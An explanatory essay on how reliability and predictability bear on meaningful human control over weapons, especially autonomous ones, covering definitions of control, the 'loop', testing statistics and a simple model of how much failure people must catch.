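# Reliability, predictability and human control over objects and weapons

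## What does it mean to control an object or a weapon?

According to one account, how much control people must keep over an object depends on its reliability (how often it does the task its user sets) and its predictability (how accurately the user can foresee what it will do). For weapons, the account supports legal rules that require strong human involvement wherever nobody can foresee or rely on the weapon's behaviour.

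That argument depends heavily on the word "control", which people who debate weapons use loosely. A soldier controls a rifle in one sense and the course of a firefight in another. In *The contours of control*, Shepherd (2013) complained that philosophers described special kinds of control (managerial, attentional, rational and so on) while pursuing other topics, and that nobody had a general account of control, so he set out to supply one.

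### Control as a matter of degree

Shepherd begins with the example of Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who has never hit a home run. Frankie shuts his eyes, swings as hard as he can and, by luck, sends the ball over the fence. He intended to hit a home run, and that intention caused the swing that produced it. But he had hardly any control over the result, because he could not repeat it. If the pitch had been a mile an hour faster or an inch lower, he would almost certainly have missed.

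Shepherd measures a person's control over carrying out an intention by how often they would succeed across a large number of circumstances that differ in chosen ways. The intention stays fixed, and an attempt succeeds if the behaviour matches it closely enough. The share of successes is the person's degree of control for that intention. In his example, Bill throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 different circumstances and hits it 11 times, so his control at that standard is 0.11. But 46 of his darts land within an inch of the bullseye and 82 within five inches. All three figures describe Bill's control correctly, each for its own standard of success, and Shepherd doubts that talk of a person's "total" control refers to anything precise.

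The choice of circumstances matters as much as the standard. Shepherd calls control "narrow" when only the person's own condition varies (attention, fatigue, stray thoughts) and "wide" when the surroundings vary too. An amateur darts player may throw well in his own pub with his own darts and badly anywhere else, while a professional succeeds at the same rate in almost any room. A weapon's performance can similarly differ between a test range and a battlefield. Shepherd requires the set of circumstances to be large and "well-selected", by which he means roughly that it gives an interesting measure. This is the least developed part of his account, because the easier the chosen circumstances, the more control a person will find. Two people who disagree about a weapon therefore cannot settle the matter with a success rate until they agree on where and against what it will be used.

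Shepherd was writing about people's control of their own behaviour, but his account extends easily to objects, because he is willing to count a tool as part of its user's physical make-up and because one version of his measure counts success at reaching a goal. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control in much the same way, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them through action and not by chance. To control an object, then, is to be able to bring its behaviour into line with an intention across a range of circumstances, and people can have this ability to different degrees.

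A hammer is a simple case of control. It does nothing by itself, so almost all the variation in the result comes from the carpenter, who sees where each blow lands and adjusts the next one.

A dog moves on its own, and how much control a person has over it depends heavily on who is holding the lead. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* points out that an owner may easily predict a dog that is utterly unpredictable to a stranger. Control therefore falls when the owner hands the lead to a stranger, even though the dog has not changed.

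A soldier who throws a grenade chooses the place, moment and force of the throw, but cannot correct the throw or control the fuse and the blast afterwards. The philosopher Nathan Wood adds in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) that a grenade cannot distinguish between targets, so a soldier must consider whether it is acceptable to use grenades in a building before throwing one into it.

The grenade also illustrates a disagreement about what control is. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Miller, 2025) treats control as a relation between a controller and the thing controlled, and one of its conditions is that the controller uses feedback to monitor and correct what the thing does. Read strictly, this condition means that nobody controls a grenade in flight. Shepherd measures control by how often the grenade bursts where the thrower meant it to, so a practised thrower may have a high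 degree of control. Much of the later argument about weapons that nobody can recall after launch repeats this disagreement. Both philosophers still think that control comes in degrees and that unpredictability lowers it without necessarily ending it.

### The thing, its use and the outcome

A person with a working rifle has control over the rifle itself, because it points where he points it and fires when, and only when, he pulls the trigger. Control over its use is different and requires him to decide whether to fire, when, and at whom, with enough knowledge of the situation to decide well. He has a third kind of control, over the outcome, to the extent that the bullet hits what he meant to hit and nothing else.

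People often control a weapon without controlling where its projectiles land. In Wood's example, someone who fires blindly into the air has no meaningful control over where each bullet comes down, but clearly controls the gun and is exercising that control in a negligent and criminal way. Wind can also push a bullet off course without reducing the shooter's control of the rifle. If wind did remove that control, Wood remarks, soldiers could control their weapons only in fair weather.

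A shot can go astray without the shooter losing control of the weapon, but this does not settle how much control over the outcome a shooter ought to have. Wind reduces that control by degrees. A marksman who reads the breeze and adjusts his aim keeps most of his control over where the bullet goes, while one who fires in a gale with a crowd behind the target keeps very little, even though the rifle works as well as ever. The difference matters under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, because its rule of distinction requires fighters to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects.

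Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radio and radar emissions, are a more complicated example of how control over a weapon differs from control over its effects. Such a missile generally locks on to the strongest source within its search area and cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. If a commander launches it where both are operating, it may destroy the civilian one while working exactly as designed. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* blames the people who used the missile there. That seems right, and it means that people can have near-perfect control over a weapon and still cause a disaster. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, makes the related point that a machine's action may be predictable while its results in a particular place are surprising.

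### Autonomous weapons and "the loop"

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The person who launches it may decide what kind of target it attacks and where, but does not choose the particular vehicle or radar it strikes. The US Department of Defense uses a definition of this kind, which expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and note its breadth. A purely mechanical device can meet the definition. Landmines, anti-radiation missiles and missile interceptors all meet it, and armed forces have had them for decades.

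Other definitions are much more demanding. The British Ministry of Defence used to reserve "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say it had no fully autonomous weapons. Some scholars require that a system be able to change its internal states, and perhaps its own operating rules, without human intervention. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that learns and alters its program in the field almost certainly could not pass the testing that armed forces must do before deploying it, and that defining autonomy this way therefore assumes from the start that nobody could control an autonomous weapon. This objection is especially relevant here because a definition should leave open whether an autonomous weapon is predictable, so that people can find out by examining the weapon.

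People who define "autonomous" differently can seem to disagree about facts. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) says it is difficult to name any fully autonomous weapon that a military has successfully deployed. Under the standard view, militaries have successfully deployed many such weapons, some of them very old.

Lundgren and Wood propose two changes to the standard wording. It could cover living things, from combat dogs to human soldiers, so they limit it to "machine-based" weapons. Read strictly, a rule about weapons that *can* select and engage targets would also stop applying to a weapon that has broken down, which is when people would most want a rule, so they add "if properly functioning". The draft by the CCW GGE LAWS (2025), the group of government experts that discusses these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, specifies that a weapon still counts as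 autonomous even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in September that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons.

Soldiers and diplomats often describe the human role in controlling weapons in terms of a "loop", the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack.

- **In the loop**, a human takes part in each decision to engage. The American Predator, a drone that a crew flies from a distance, is an example: it fires at what its operators choose.
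- **On the loop**, the weapon can engage by itself while a human watches and can override it. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, works in this way when its crew sets it to fire automatically and stands by to stop it.
- **Off the loop**, a human can do neither after launch. The Harpy flies over a wide area, searches for radars and dives into one when it finds it. UNIDIR lists it among the deployed weapons that operate without human approval of specific targets.

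The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a way of operating more than a type of machine, and one weapon may move between them, as Phalanx does when its crew changes the setting. Wood notes that defences against missiles often do not require a human in or on the loop. The terms also do not measure control. An operator who approves every strike on a screen, in seconds and without understanding what the computer has found, is in the loop but has very little control. A soldier who throws a grenade can do nothing once it has left his hand, but may still have had firm control over what would happen.

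### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" has dominated the debate. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) states the two premises behind it. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts him, without clarity or awareness, is not in control in any substantive sense. The phrase includes the word "meaningful" because the presence of a human is not enough.

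Richard Moyes introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 through Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, in a commentary on the UK government's policy on fully autonomous weapons. UNIDIR found earlier references to "human control" in a statement that a group of experts issued in Berlin in 2010 and in the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" and called for such control over *individual attacks*. It wanted efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons to centre on a definition of that control.

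The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly beyond the people who wanted a prohibition. At a UN meeting of experts in May 2014, many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion, though others thought it needed more work. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* describes human control as a watchword that gained ground across the spectrum of opinion. UNIDIR's explanation is largely practical. Diplomats without technical training could use the phrase, it named an aim that governments might share, and it did not require them to forecast what machines would be able to do. It was also consistent with the existing law of war, which assumes some human judgement and holds people responsible for their decisions.

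The phrase "meaningful human control" was useful partly because nobody had to say exactly what it meant. Roff and Moyes write that its users left the particulars open to encourage conversation and agreement, and that "meaningful" serves mainly as a sign that the parties still have to define the concept together. Where to draw the line would be a political decision as well as a technical one. UNIDIR thought that a precise definition might never be necessary, since treaties on the law of war already rely on terms such as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them.

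The phrase "meaningful human control" was left open to interpretation. UNIDIR noticed as early as 2014 that people were dropping Article 36's reference to individual attacks, so that some meant control over the weapon, some control over its critical functions and some control over each attack. A government can accept one of these meanings and reject another while using the same phrase. Wood argues that if the phrase requires a human to control every individual attack directly, it amounts to a disguised ban and would also rule out missile defence systems that few people object to. He thinks that human control remains necessary, but that people can establish it before launch. Philosophers have offered fuller theories, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), for example, argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that control depends on a system's responsiveness to human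 reasons. The UN experts have since come to prefer the wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Roff and Moyes offered a provisional list of what strengthens human control over any technology. It includes accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability afterwards. They put predictable, reliable and transparent technology first because they see predictability and reliability as the main ways people can tell whether the things they have made still work as intended.

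## What are reliability and predictability, and how do they differ?

Reliability is the probability that a thing performs a given task for a given user in given conditions. Predictability is how accurately a given person can forecast what it will do in those conditions. If a rifle fires on 99 of every 100 trigger pulls in a temperate forest, its reliability there is 0.99. Its predictability depends on how well a soldier can tell which pull will fail, and one soldier may be much better at this than another.

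*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats reliability as a measure of how often a system fails and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. According to the paper, reliability is a concern with any complex machine, while predictability is a particular problem with autonomous ones.

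### Reliability depends on the task, the user and the conditions

Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that no weapon is reliable without qualification. Even a measure as simple as how often a rifle jams depends on where the rifle is used. It may hardly ever jam in a laboratory, jam a little more in a temperate forest, more again in a tropical forest or swamp, and most in a sandy desert. A rifle that works well can become unreliable an hour later in a sandstorm.

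The user also matters. Wood compares a random person firing the rifle in a laboratory with a trained marine firing it in the desert. The marine clears sand from the breech and tries to keep more out, so he may achieve what he wants with the rifle more often than the novice, despite far worse conditions. Wood suggests that reliability may be a property of how a weapon is used more than of the weapon itself. The "user" of an autonomous weapon is a whole crew, including the people who maintain its body, fix its software and load its ammunition. A laboratory test leaves out most of their work. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) similarly argues that the US Army should look beyond the reliability of an AI model to how well the model fits the team that works with it.

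Which of two rifles is more reliable can depend on where they are fired. Suppose rifle A jams once in 1,000 shots in forest and 20 times in 1,000 in desert, while rifle B jams five times in 1,000 in both. For an army that fires nine-tenths of its shots in forest, A is better, with an average of 2.9 jams per 1,000 shots against B's 5. If the army fires half its shots in desert, A's average rises to 10.5 and B is better. A test report should therefore be a table with a row for each environment, because an average is useful only to someone who knows which environments went into it and in what proportions.

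Wood slightly overstates the point when he treats general statements about reliability as bound to mislead. If one rifle jammed less than another in every environment and in every soldier's hands, we could call it more reliable without qualification. Such clear cases are probably rare among weapons that compete for the same contract.

### Predictability depends on who makes the forecast

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, develops the example of the dog that only its owner can predict by describing his own dog, Buddy, who has at least six distinct ways of sniffing. One means that Buddy is looking for a place to relieve himself, and another means that he knows there is food nearby and hopes to reach it before Wood does. A stranger sees only a dog sniffing. Wood could explain that the food sniff is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would have to ask what it is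 faster than.

Forecasters have a standard measure of this kind of skill, the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose an event happens nine times in ten. Someone who forecasts 0.9 every time is off by 0.1 on nine occasions and by 0.9 on the tenth, so their score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. Someone who has no idea and always forecasts 0.5 is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. Someone who can tell in advance which occasion will be the exception scores 0. The thing they are forecasting has a reliability of 0.9 in all three cases.

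A person who knows only that a thing works with probability *p*, and forecasts *p* every time, has an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). This error is largest when *p* is one half and falls to zero when *p* is 0 or 1. A weapon that fails nine times in ten is therefore as predictable to this person as one that works nine times in ten.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses this score, subtracted from one so that higher is better, to test AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks. It also separates two skills that the score combines. A forecaster has good calibration if the things he calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time, and good discrimination if he gives higher probabilities to the successes than to the failures. The person who says 0.9 every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.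 Calibration is enough for a quartermaster deciding how many missiles to order, but a commander deciding whether to fire a particular missile needs discrimination.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each agent after it had finished a task how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models. Discrimination improved on simulated customer-service work but not on a set of general research tasks, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. None of the tasks were military, and the forecasts came from the agents themselves. A weapon that could recognise its own likely failures would help its users, but human control depends on the forecast a person makes before and during an attack. *PredictaBoard* (2025) comes closer to that by using an outside forecaster, which estimates from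 each question how likely a language model is to answer it correctly.

### Kinds of predictability

Predictability also depends on what is being predicted. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) separates technical predictability, roughly whether a system performs as well as it did before, from operational predictability, which is whether people can anticipate its individual actions. Whether they can anticipate the outcome of its use is a separate question. His example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. The drone may be exceptionally reliable and technically predictable, but the people who send it in cannot know exactly what it will do because they cannot know what it will find.

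Wood replies that the same is true of a human scout, and even of a simple computer program that always gives the same output for the same input. He thinks people should ask what the drone will do *given* each situation it might meet. This is a fair answer to the view that autonomy alone makes a machine unpredictable, but a commander also needs to know which situations the machine will meet. Even if he knows exactly how a missile responds to each kind of radio source, he will forecast its behaviour poorly if he knows little about which sources are switched on where it is going.

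The ICRC similarly distinguishes two senses of predictability. The narrow sense is knowing the process by which a system carries out a task, and the broad sense is knowing the outcome. All autonomous systems are unpredictable to some degree in the broad sense, because their surroundings trigger their actions. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense too.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that for many systems it makes more sense to predict performance or safety than the full course of behaviour. If a mapping drone comes back with a correct map, it doesn't matter whether it turned left or right at a junction. With a weapon, though, the choice of target is part of the behaviour, and it is what people most need to know in advance. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, conclude that predictability is not static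 and cannot be measured universally, because it depends on the surroundings and on how well the operator can understand the system.

### How reliability and predictability come apart

A good hand grenade is both reliable and predictable. It produces much the same blast every time, so instructors can describe the danger to recruits and train them to allow for it.

Suppose that one grenade in ten is a dud, at random. A soldier who knows this cannot say which grenade will fail, and the lowest average squared error his forecasts can achieve is 0.09. He can still plan around the rate by carrying spares and treating every unexploded grenade as live. If instead all the duds come from crates that got wet, the failure rate is the same, but a soldier who knows about the crates can avoid nearly every failure. As Rabanser and colleagues observe, an average success rate does not show whether a system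 fails on specific, foreseeable tasks or at random.

The anti-radiation missile that destroys a civilian transmitter is a different case, because nothing in it has failed. Its reliability depends on how one defines its task. It may hit the strongest radio source within the search area almost every time, anywhere, but if its task is to hit only enemy radars, it may do well over an empty desert and badly near a town. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* describes such missiles as ones that "predictably misbehave". The missile is still unsafe in a town, but because its behaviour is predictable, a competent user would know not to fire it there.

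A trained combat dog is dependable even though nobody can inspect its reasons. Engineers call a system opaque when they can see its inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other. Dogs and people are both opaque in this sense. Wood uses dogs to argue that opacity and unpredictability are separate problems. An animal psychologist may explain what drives dogs in general, but the handler will usually be better at predicting what a particular dog is about to do. Explanations can even mislead. Wood cites an image-recognition program that marked the parts of a photograph it had relied on. The marks supporting "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as those supporting "transverse flute".

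Wood wants soldiers to become "handlers" of opaque weapons the way people become dog handlers, through long joint training with one particular system. He admits that dogs and machines differ in many respects. One difference, how quickly they can change, seems to count heavily against the comparison. A handler gets to know a dog over years, and its habits change slowly, but a software update can change a weapon overnight and make the handler's experience with it out of date.

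### Does reliability require predictability?

Wood claims that for anyone to deem a system reliable, "it must at least be predictable", because a person who cannot predict what it will do in some scenario has no grounds for relying on it there. This claim is about a person's judgment of reliability, and someone who judges a rifle to be 99% reliable is already forecasting that it will fire with probability 0.99. If he is right, his average squared error is only 0.0099. A user who knows that a rifle is highly reliable can therefore predict its behaviour well, at least as to whether it will fire.

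A weapon can also be reliable without anyone knowing it. Suppose a soldier picks up an unfamiliar enemy rifle that would fire 99 times in 100. He has no idea whether it works, so he forecasts 0.5 and has an average error of 0.25. The rifle is reliable, but he cannot predict it and so has no reason to depend on it. Wood's claim therefore holds in part, because people need predictability to rely on a thing responsibly, even though the thing can work without it. Wood also infers that reliability must vary from user to user because predictability does. That does not follow if reliability means how often a thing works. His example of a marine in the desert supports the same conclusion better, since the marine's skill changes how often the rifle does its job.

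A user can know that a thing will succeed while knowing very little about how. A casual chess player can be almost certain that a strong chess program will beat him and be unable to predict most of its moves. This is harmless in chess, but with weapons the manner of success may matter a great deal, and so does the manner of failure. Suppose two weapons each hit the right target 99 times in 100. When the first misses, it drops into the sea, but when the second misses, it may strike anything within ten kilometres. A user who forecasts success at 0.99 earns the same score for both. He can predict equally well whether each will fail, but only for the first can he predict what a miss will do. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep the severity of failures out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm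 in the remaining 1%.

Predictability does not depend on reliability. A rifle with a broken firing pin is useless, but its failure to fire is entirely predictable. Similarly, an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency, which compares repeated attempts at the same task.

### What testing can show

People can learn a weapon's reliability by trying it many times, but high reliability takes a large number of trials to establish. Suppose a weapon fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. The limit is roughly 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − *p* is about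 −*p*. After 100 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they need about 30,000 trials if none fails, or about 47,000 if one does.

The calculation shows only that if the weapon's failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* firings without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. The actual rate may be far below that bound. Few armed forces can fire an expensive missile 30,000 times, and sixty firings without a failure only lower the bound to one in twenty.

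The result also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Thirty thousand trials without a failure in a temperate forest would tell a tester almost nothing about how reliable Wood's rifle is in the desert. The tester would need a new set of trials for each environment, or 300,000 trials for ten environments.

Engineers cannot confirm extremely low failure rates by trials alone. The US aviation regulator's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming this by trials would take about three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. Aviation and nuclear engineers therefore also analyse how the parts work and list the ways they could fail, so that their knowledge of the design covers what the tests do not.

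### Why learning systems and enemies weaken the evidence

Machine learning removes much of that knowledge. The program adjusts itself to a large set of examples, and nobody writes out the rules it ends up following. With most mechanical devices, tests at 10 and 30 degrees are good evidence about what happens at 20. But *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that in learned models small changes in input may produce chaotic changes in output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee their behaviour. Two successful tests may therefore show little about a case that seems to a person to lie between them. Wood adds that training can never include every object from every angle in every kind of weather, so these systems will nearly always have some capacity to surprise their users. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled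 Systems* (2026) says that giving an opaque system authority to attack could lead to mistaken attacks that nobody could have foreseen.

An AI model may give different results even for the same input. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' adjustable randomness set to zero where the developers allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, although most coped well with technical faults. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. The study is good evidence that a more capable model isn't necessarily more reliable, but it covers only two sets of tasks and one way of building the agent for each, so it would be rash to apply its figures to a targeting system.

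A system that keeps learning after deployment gradually becomes different from the one that was tested. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes a US defence study that found conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts." The problem now also affects systems that their makers would not describe as learning in service. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and promised to test it rigorously. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how rigorous such testing can be. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, found eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that AI agents weaken all eight. For instance, an agent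 that keeps a memory changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change.

Combining components or systems creates further problems. If ten components each work 99% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten will work about 90% of the time. But this figure is only valid if interactions between the components cause no new problems. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions within and between systems can create unintended feedback loops, especially in swarms and where machine learning is involved. Richard and colleagues add that two components can each produce valid outputs that conflict with each other. Testing the components separately will not reveal such conflicts.

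Test statistics are least dependable when an enemy is trying to cause failures. The 3/*n* rule assumes that conditions in the field turn up roughly as they did in the tests. An opponent who discovers that a certain paint pattern makes a system classify a tank as a school bus will put that pattern on every tank. A failure that occurred once in 10,000 random trials may then happen in every engagement, and the original figure, though correct for the trials, no longer predicts the failure rate in the field. The ICRC says that the vulnerability of machine learning to such tricks worsens the core problems of both predictability and reliability. UNIDIR, introducing a later report by Holland Michel, calls the resulting failures "known unknowns" because people can be sure that they will happen but cannot anticipate what they will be.

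Testing is still useful despite these difficulties. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) regards unpredictability as inherent in language models but holds that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Richard and colleagues think that broad claims about how a whole system will behave go beyond the evidence, but that testers may be able to support narrower claims as their methods mature. For example, testers might show that a system works within a closely defined mission, that its software enforces certain limits while it runs, or that its results vary by no more than a known amount between runs. Richard and colleagues also want the evidence to have an expiry date and a named owner, so that someone has to decide again, after the system is in service, whether the old tests still describe it.

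## Why should a less reliable or less predictable thing need more human control?

A gas heater with a good thermostat can run all night while its owner sleeps. If the thermostat sometimes sticks, the owner should stay up and watch the heater, or switch it off before bed. People reason in much the same way when they argue that unreliable and unpredictable weapons need strong human control. Their argument has four steps:

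1. People who use a dangerous thing must keep the risk of wrongful harm below some limit.
2. That risk depends on how often the thing fails and on how many of its failures people prevent from doing harm.
3. So the more often the thing fails, the larger the share of failures people must prevent.
4. Preventing failures takes human control, so a less dependable thing needs more of it.

Harm is wrongful if the user had no right to cause it. Soldiers may destroy an enemy tank, but not a school bus that their missile's software has classified as a tank. The argument applies only to things that can cause such harm. Nobody needs to supervise a ballpoint pen, for example, even one that fails one time in ten and is therefore less reliable than almost any rifle.

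### A simple model

A small model makes the argument easier to examine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Let *r* be the reliability of a weapon, *c* the share of its failures that people prevent from doing harm, and *t* the highest tolerable rate of wrongful harm. The weapon fails in 1 − *r* of its uses and people miss 1 − *c* of those failures, so they stay within the limit if

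(1 − *r*)(1 − *c*) ≤ *t*.

Solving for *c* shows that people must prevent at least 1 − *t*/(1 − *r*) of the failures. If the limit is one wrongful harm in 10,000 uses, the requirement falls quickly as the weapon improves:

| How often the weapon fails | Share of failures people must prevent |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 |

Whether a weapon as good as the one in the last row really needs no human involvement is a separate question.

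When a weapon is less predictable, its users get less control from the weapon working properly, so people have to step in more to keep the same control overall. In every row of the table, 9,999 uses in 10,000 end without wrongful harm if people do exactly what the formula requires. Shepherd's measure counts how often a result matches an intention, so on that measure users have the same degree of control over this outcome in every row. The rows differ in how much of that control comes from the weapon and how much comes from people stepping in.

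The formula treats every failure as harmful unless somebody prevents the harm, which is often false. Suppose a weapon fails once in 1,000 uses but falls into the sea in nine of every ten failures. It then fails harmfully only once in 10,000 uses, which is already within the limit. If it falls on a town whenever it fails, people must prevent 90% of its failures. Designers can therefore reduce the need for human control without making failures rarer. Roff and Moyes make a similar recommendation that, because all tools break, designers should build weapons that degrade gracefully, losing their function without causing a catastrophe.

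The argument also has a gap between its third and fourth steps. The third step shows that someone or something must prevent the failures, but a machine might do it. A missile could carry a device that disarms it when it strays off course, and Roff and Moyes accept that a timely intervention may come from another system rather than a human. If we count the device as part of the missile, *r* rises and people deal only with the failures that remain. The case for *human* control then depends on the factual claim that people will catch those failures better than any further device would. This is plausible when the failure is misidentifying a target, but much less plausible when it is an overheating engine, which a sensor will notice before a person does.

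The more often a weapon is used, the more total harm a fixed limit on harm per use allows. An army that launches 1,000 drones a year, at one wrongful harm in 10,000 launches, should expect one such harm every ten years. If it launches a million a year, it should expect a hundred every year. Keeping the total low therefore requires a stricter limit per use for weapons that armies use in large numbers. If a weapon fails once in 1,000 uses, people must prevent 90% of the failures to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, and 99% to meet a limit of 1 in 100,000. A cheap drone used in large numbers may therefore need more human control per launch than an expensive missile that fails just as often, even though armies buy cheap drones partly to avoid having a skilled person attend to each one.

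Finally, people can cause harm by intervening. An operator might divert a missile that was heading for the right target and send it into a house. Suppose operators make such a mistake in one out of every 5,000 engagements that would otherwise have gone well. That alone is about twice the tolerated rate, even if the operators catch every real failure. The argument therefore supports more control only where people prevent more harm than they add.

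### The two roles of predictability

A weapon can need more human control simply because people know less about it. The model so far assumes that users know the weapon's reliability, but in practice they know only what the tests support. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 trial firings without a failure support only a failure rate below about 1 in 100, so a cautious army must prevent 99% of failures. After 3,000 firings without a failure it must prevent 90%, and after 30,000, none. The weapon may have been equally good all along, which would mean the army supervised it more closely than necessary, but the army had no way of knowing this.

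The same is true when a user doesn't know *how* a weapon fails, because someone who has no idea where failed missiles land has to treat each failure as a possible disaster.

People also need predictability to prevent failures. An operator can stop a missile that is going wrong only if he recognises the problem in time, which requires some idea of what the missile should be doing. A soldier whose dud grenades all come from wet crates can avoid them, but he cannot pick out duds that occur at random. He would need more control over the random duds because he cannot exclude them from his plans, but he can exercise less.

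The model can represent this as a ceiling on *c*. Suppose that people can catch at most 60% of a weapon's failures. They miss at least 40%, so to keep wrongful harm to 1 in 10,000 uses, the weapon must fail no more than once in 4,000 uses. If it fails once in 1,000 uses, people would need to prevent 90% of its failures, which they cannot do, so an operator assigned to watch it would only appear to be in control. The 60% figure is a placeholder, because experiments are needed to find out how many failures people really catch.

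A lack of predictability can therefore increase the control a user needs while making that control harder to exercise. Suppose an army has fired a new weapon 3,000 times without a failure. On that evidence, it must still plan for one failure in 1,000, and so must prevent 90% of failures. If its operators understand the weapon too poorly to catch more than 60%, the army needs about 12,000 firings without a failure before it can use the weapon. Alternatively, it can train the operators until they catch 90%. Cutting either the failure rate or the share of missed failures to a quarter has the same effect on the risk, so in principle an army can choose whichever is cheaper.

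Less predictable weapons therefore do not always need more human control, because sometimes the correct response is not to use the weapon at all. The correct response can also change suddenly from one to the other. In an example from the philosopher Kate Devitt's *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), a drone identifies targets by combining its visual classification with confirmation from a human operator and from outside intelligence. If an enemy cuts its communications, it has only its own camera and software left. Devitt suggests that these may not be enough to justify an attack, so the drone may have to withdraw. Losing the link makes the drone's identification of targets less reliable and also removes the operator who could have compensated for this.

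### Control as a limit on uncertainty

Roff and Moyes nearly make the central argument. They say that a commander will be less able to predict outcomes meaningfully if the weapon is less predictable, reliable and transparent, if its surroundings are more complex, and if it operates over a wider area or for longer. An army could therefore compensate for a less predictable weapon by setting limits before launch that confine it to a small area and a short time.

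But Roff and Moyes treat predictable technology as only one of the elements that together make up human control. They want enough of each, so they do not think close supervision can compensate for every weakness in the technology. They also read the law of war as requiring a human to order and judge every individual attack, even with a weapon that failed once in a billion uses. Predictability is part of control in their scheme, while in the central argument it also determines how much more control people have to supply.

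Lawyers and philosophers have both worked on defining meaningful human control. Chengeta, a lawyer, did so in *Defining the Emerging Notion of "Meaningful Human Control" in Weapon Systems* (2017). The definition closest to the central argument comes from the philosopher Lisa Miracchi, who presented it at a University of Pennsylvania symposium on autonomous weapons. In *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021), she proposed defining such control by "the objects and bounds of permissible uncertainty", meaning what a user may be uncertain about and how uncertain he may be.

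Miracchi begins by arguing that the definition cannot require total information, infallibility, or the ability to call off an attack at every moment, because people already accept weapons that offer none of these. She borrows an example from the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in which a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on information from sensors and computers, and computers guide the missile to its target, but Horowitz and Scharre still consider the pilot to be in meaningful control. Their criteria are that operators make informed and conscious decisions, know enough to be sure that the attack is lawful, and are properly trained to use a weapon designed and tested for effective control. Miracchi notes that all of these criteria depend on what people know.

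Miracchi contrasts this with Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach, which would restrict every weapon to low levels of autonomy by default and let states agree on a list of exceptions. She prefers general criteria because they keep applying as technology changes. How people control a weapon then varies with what it can do and with their knowledge and skill. For instance, she asks which unforeseen events between launch and impact are likely enough that a human must be able to step in. She compares such cases with defences like Phalanx, which pose little risk to people.

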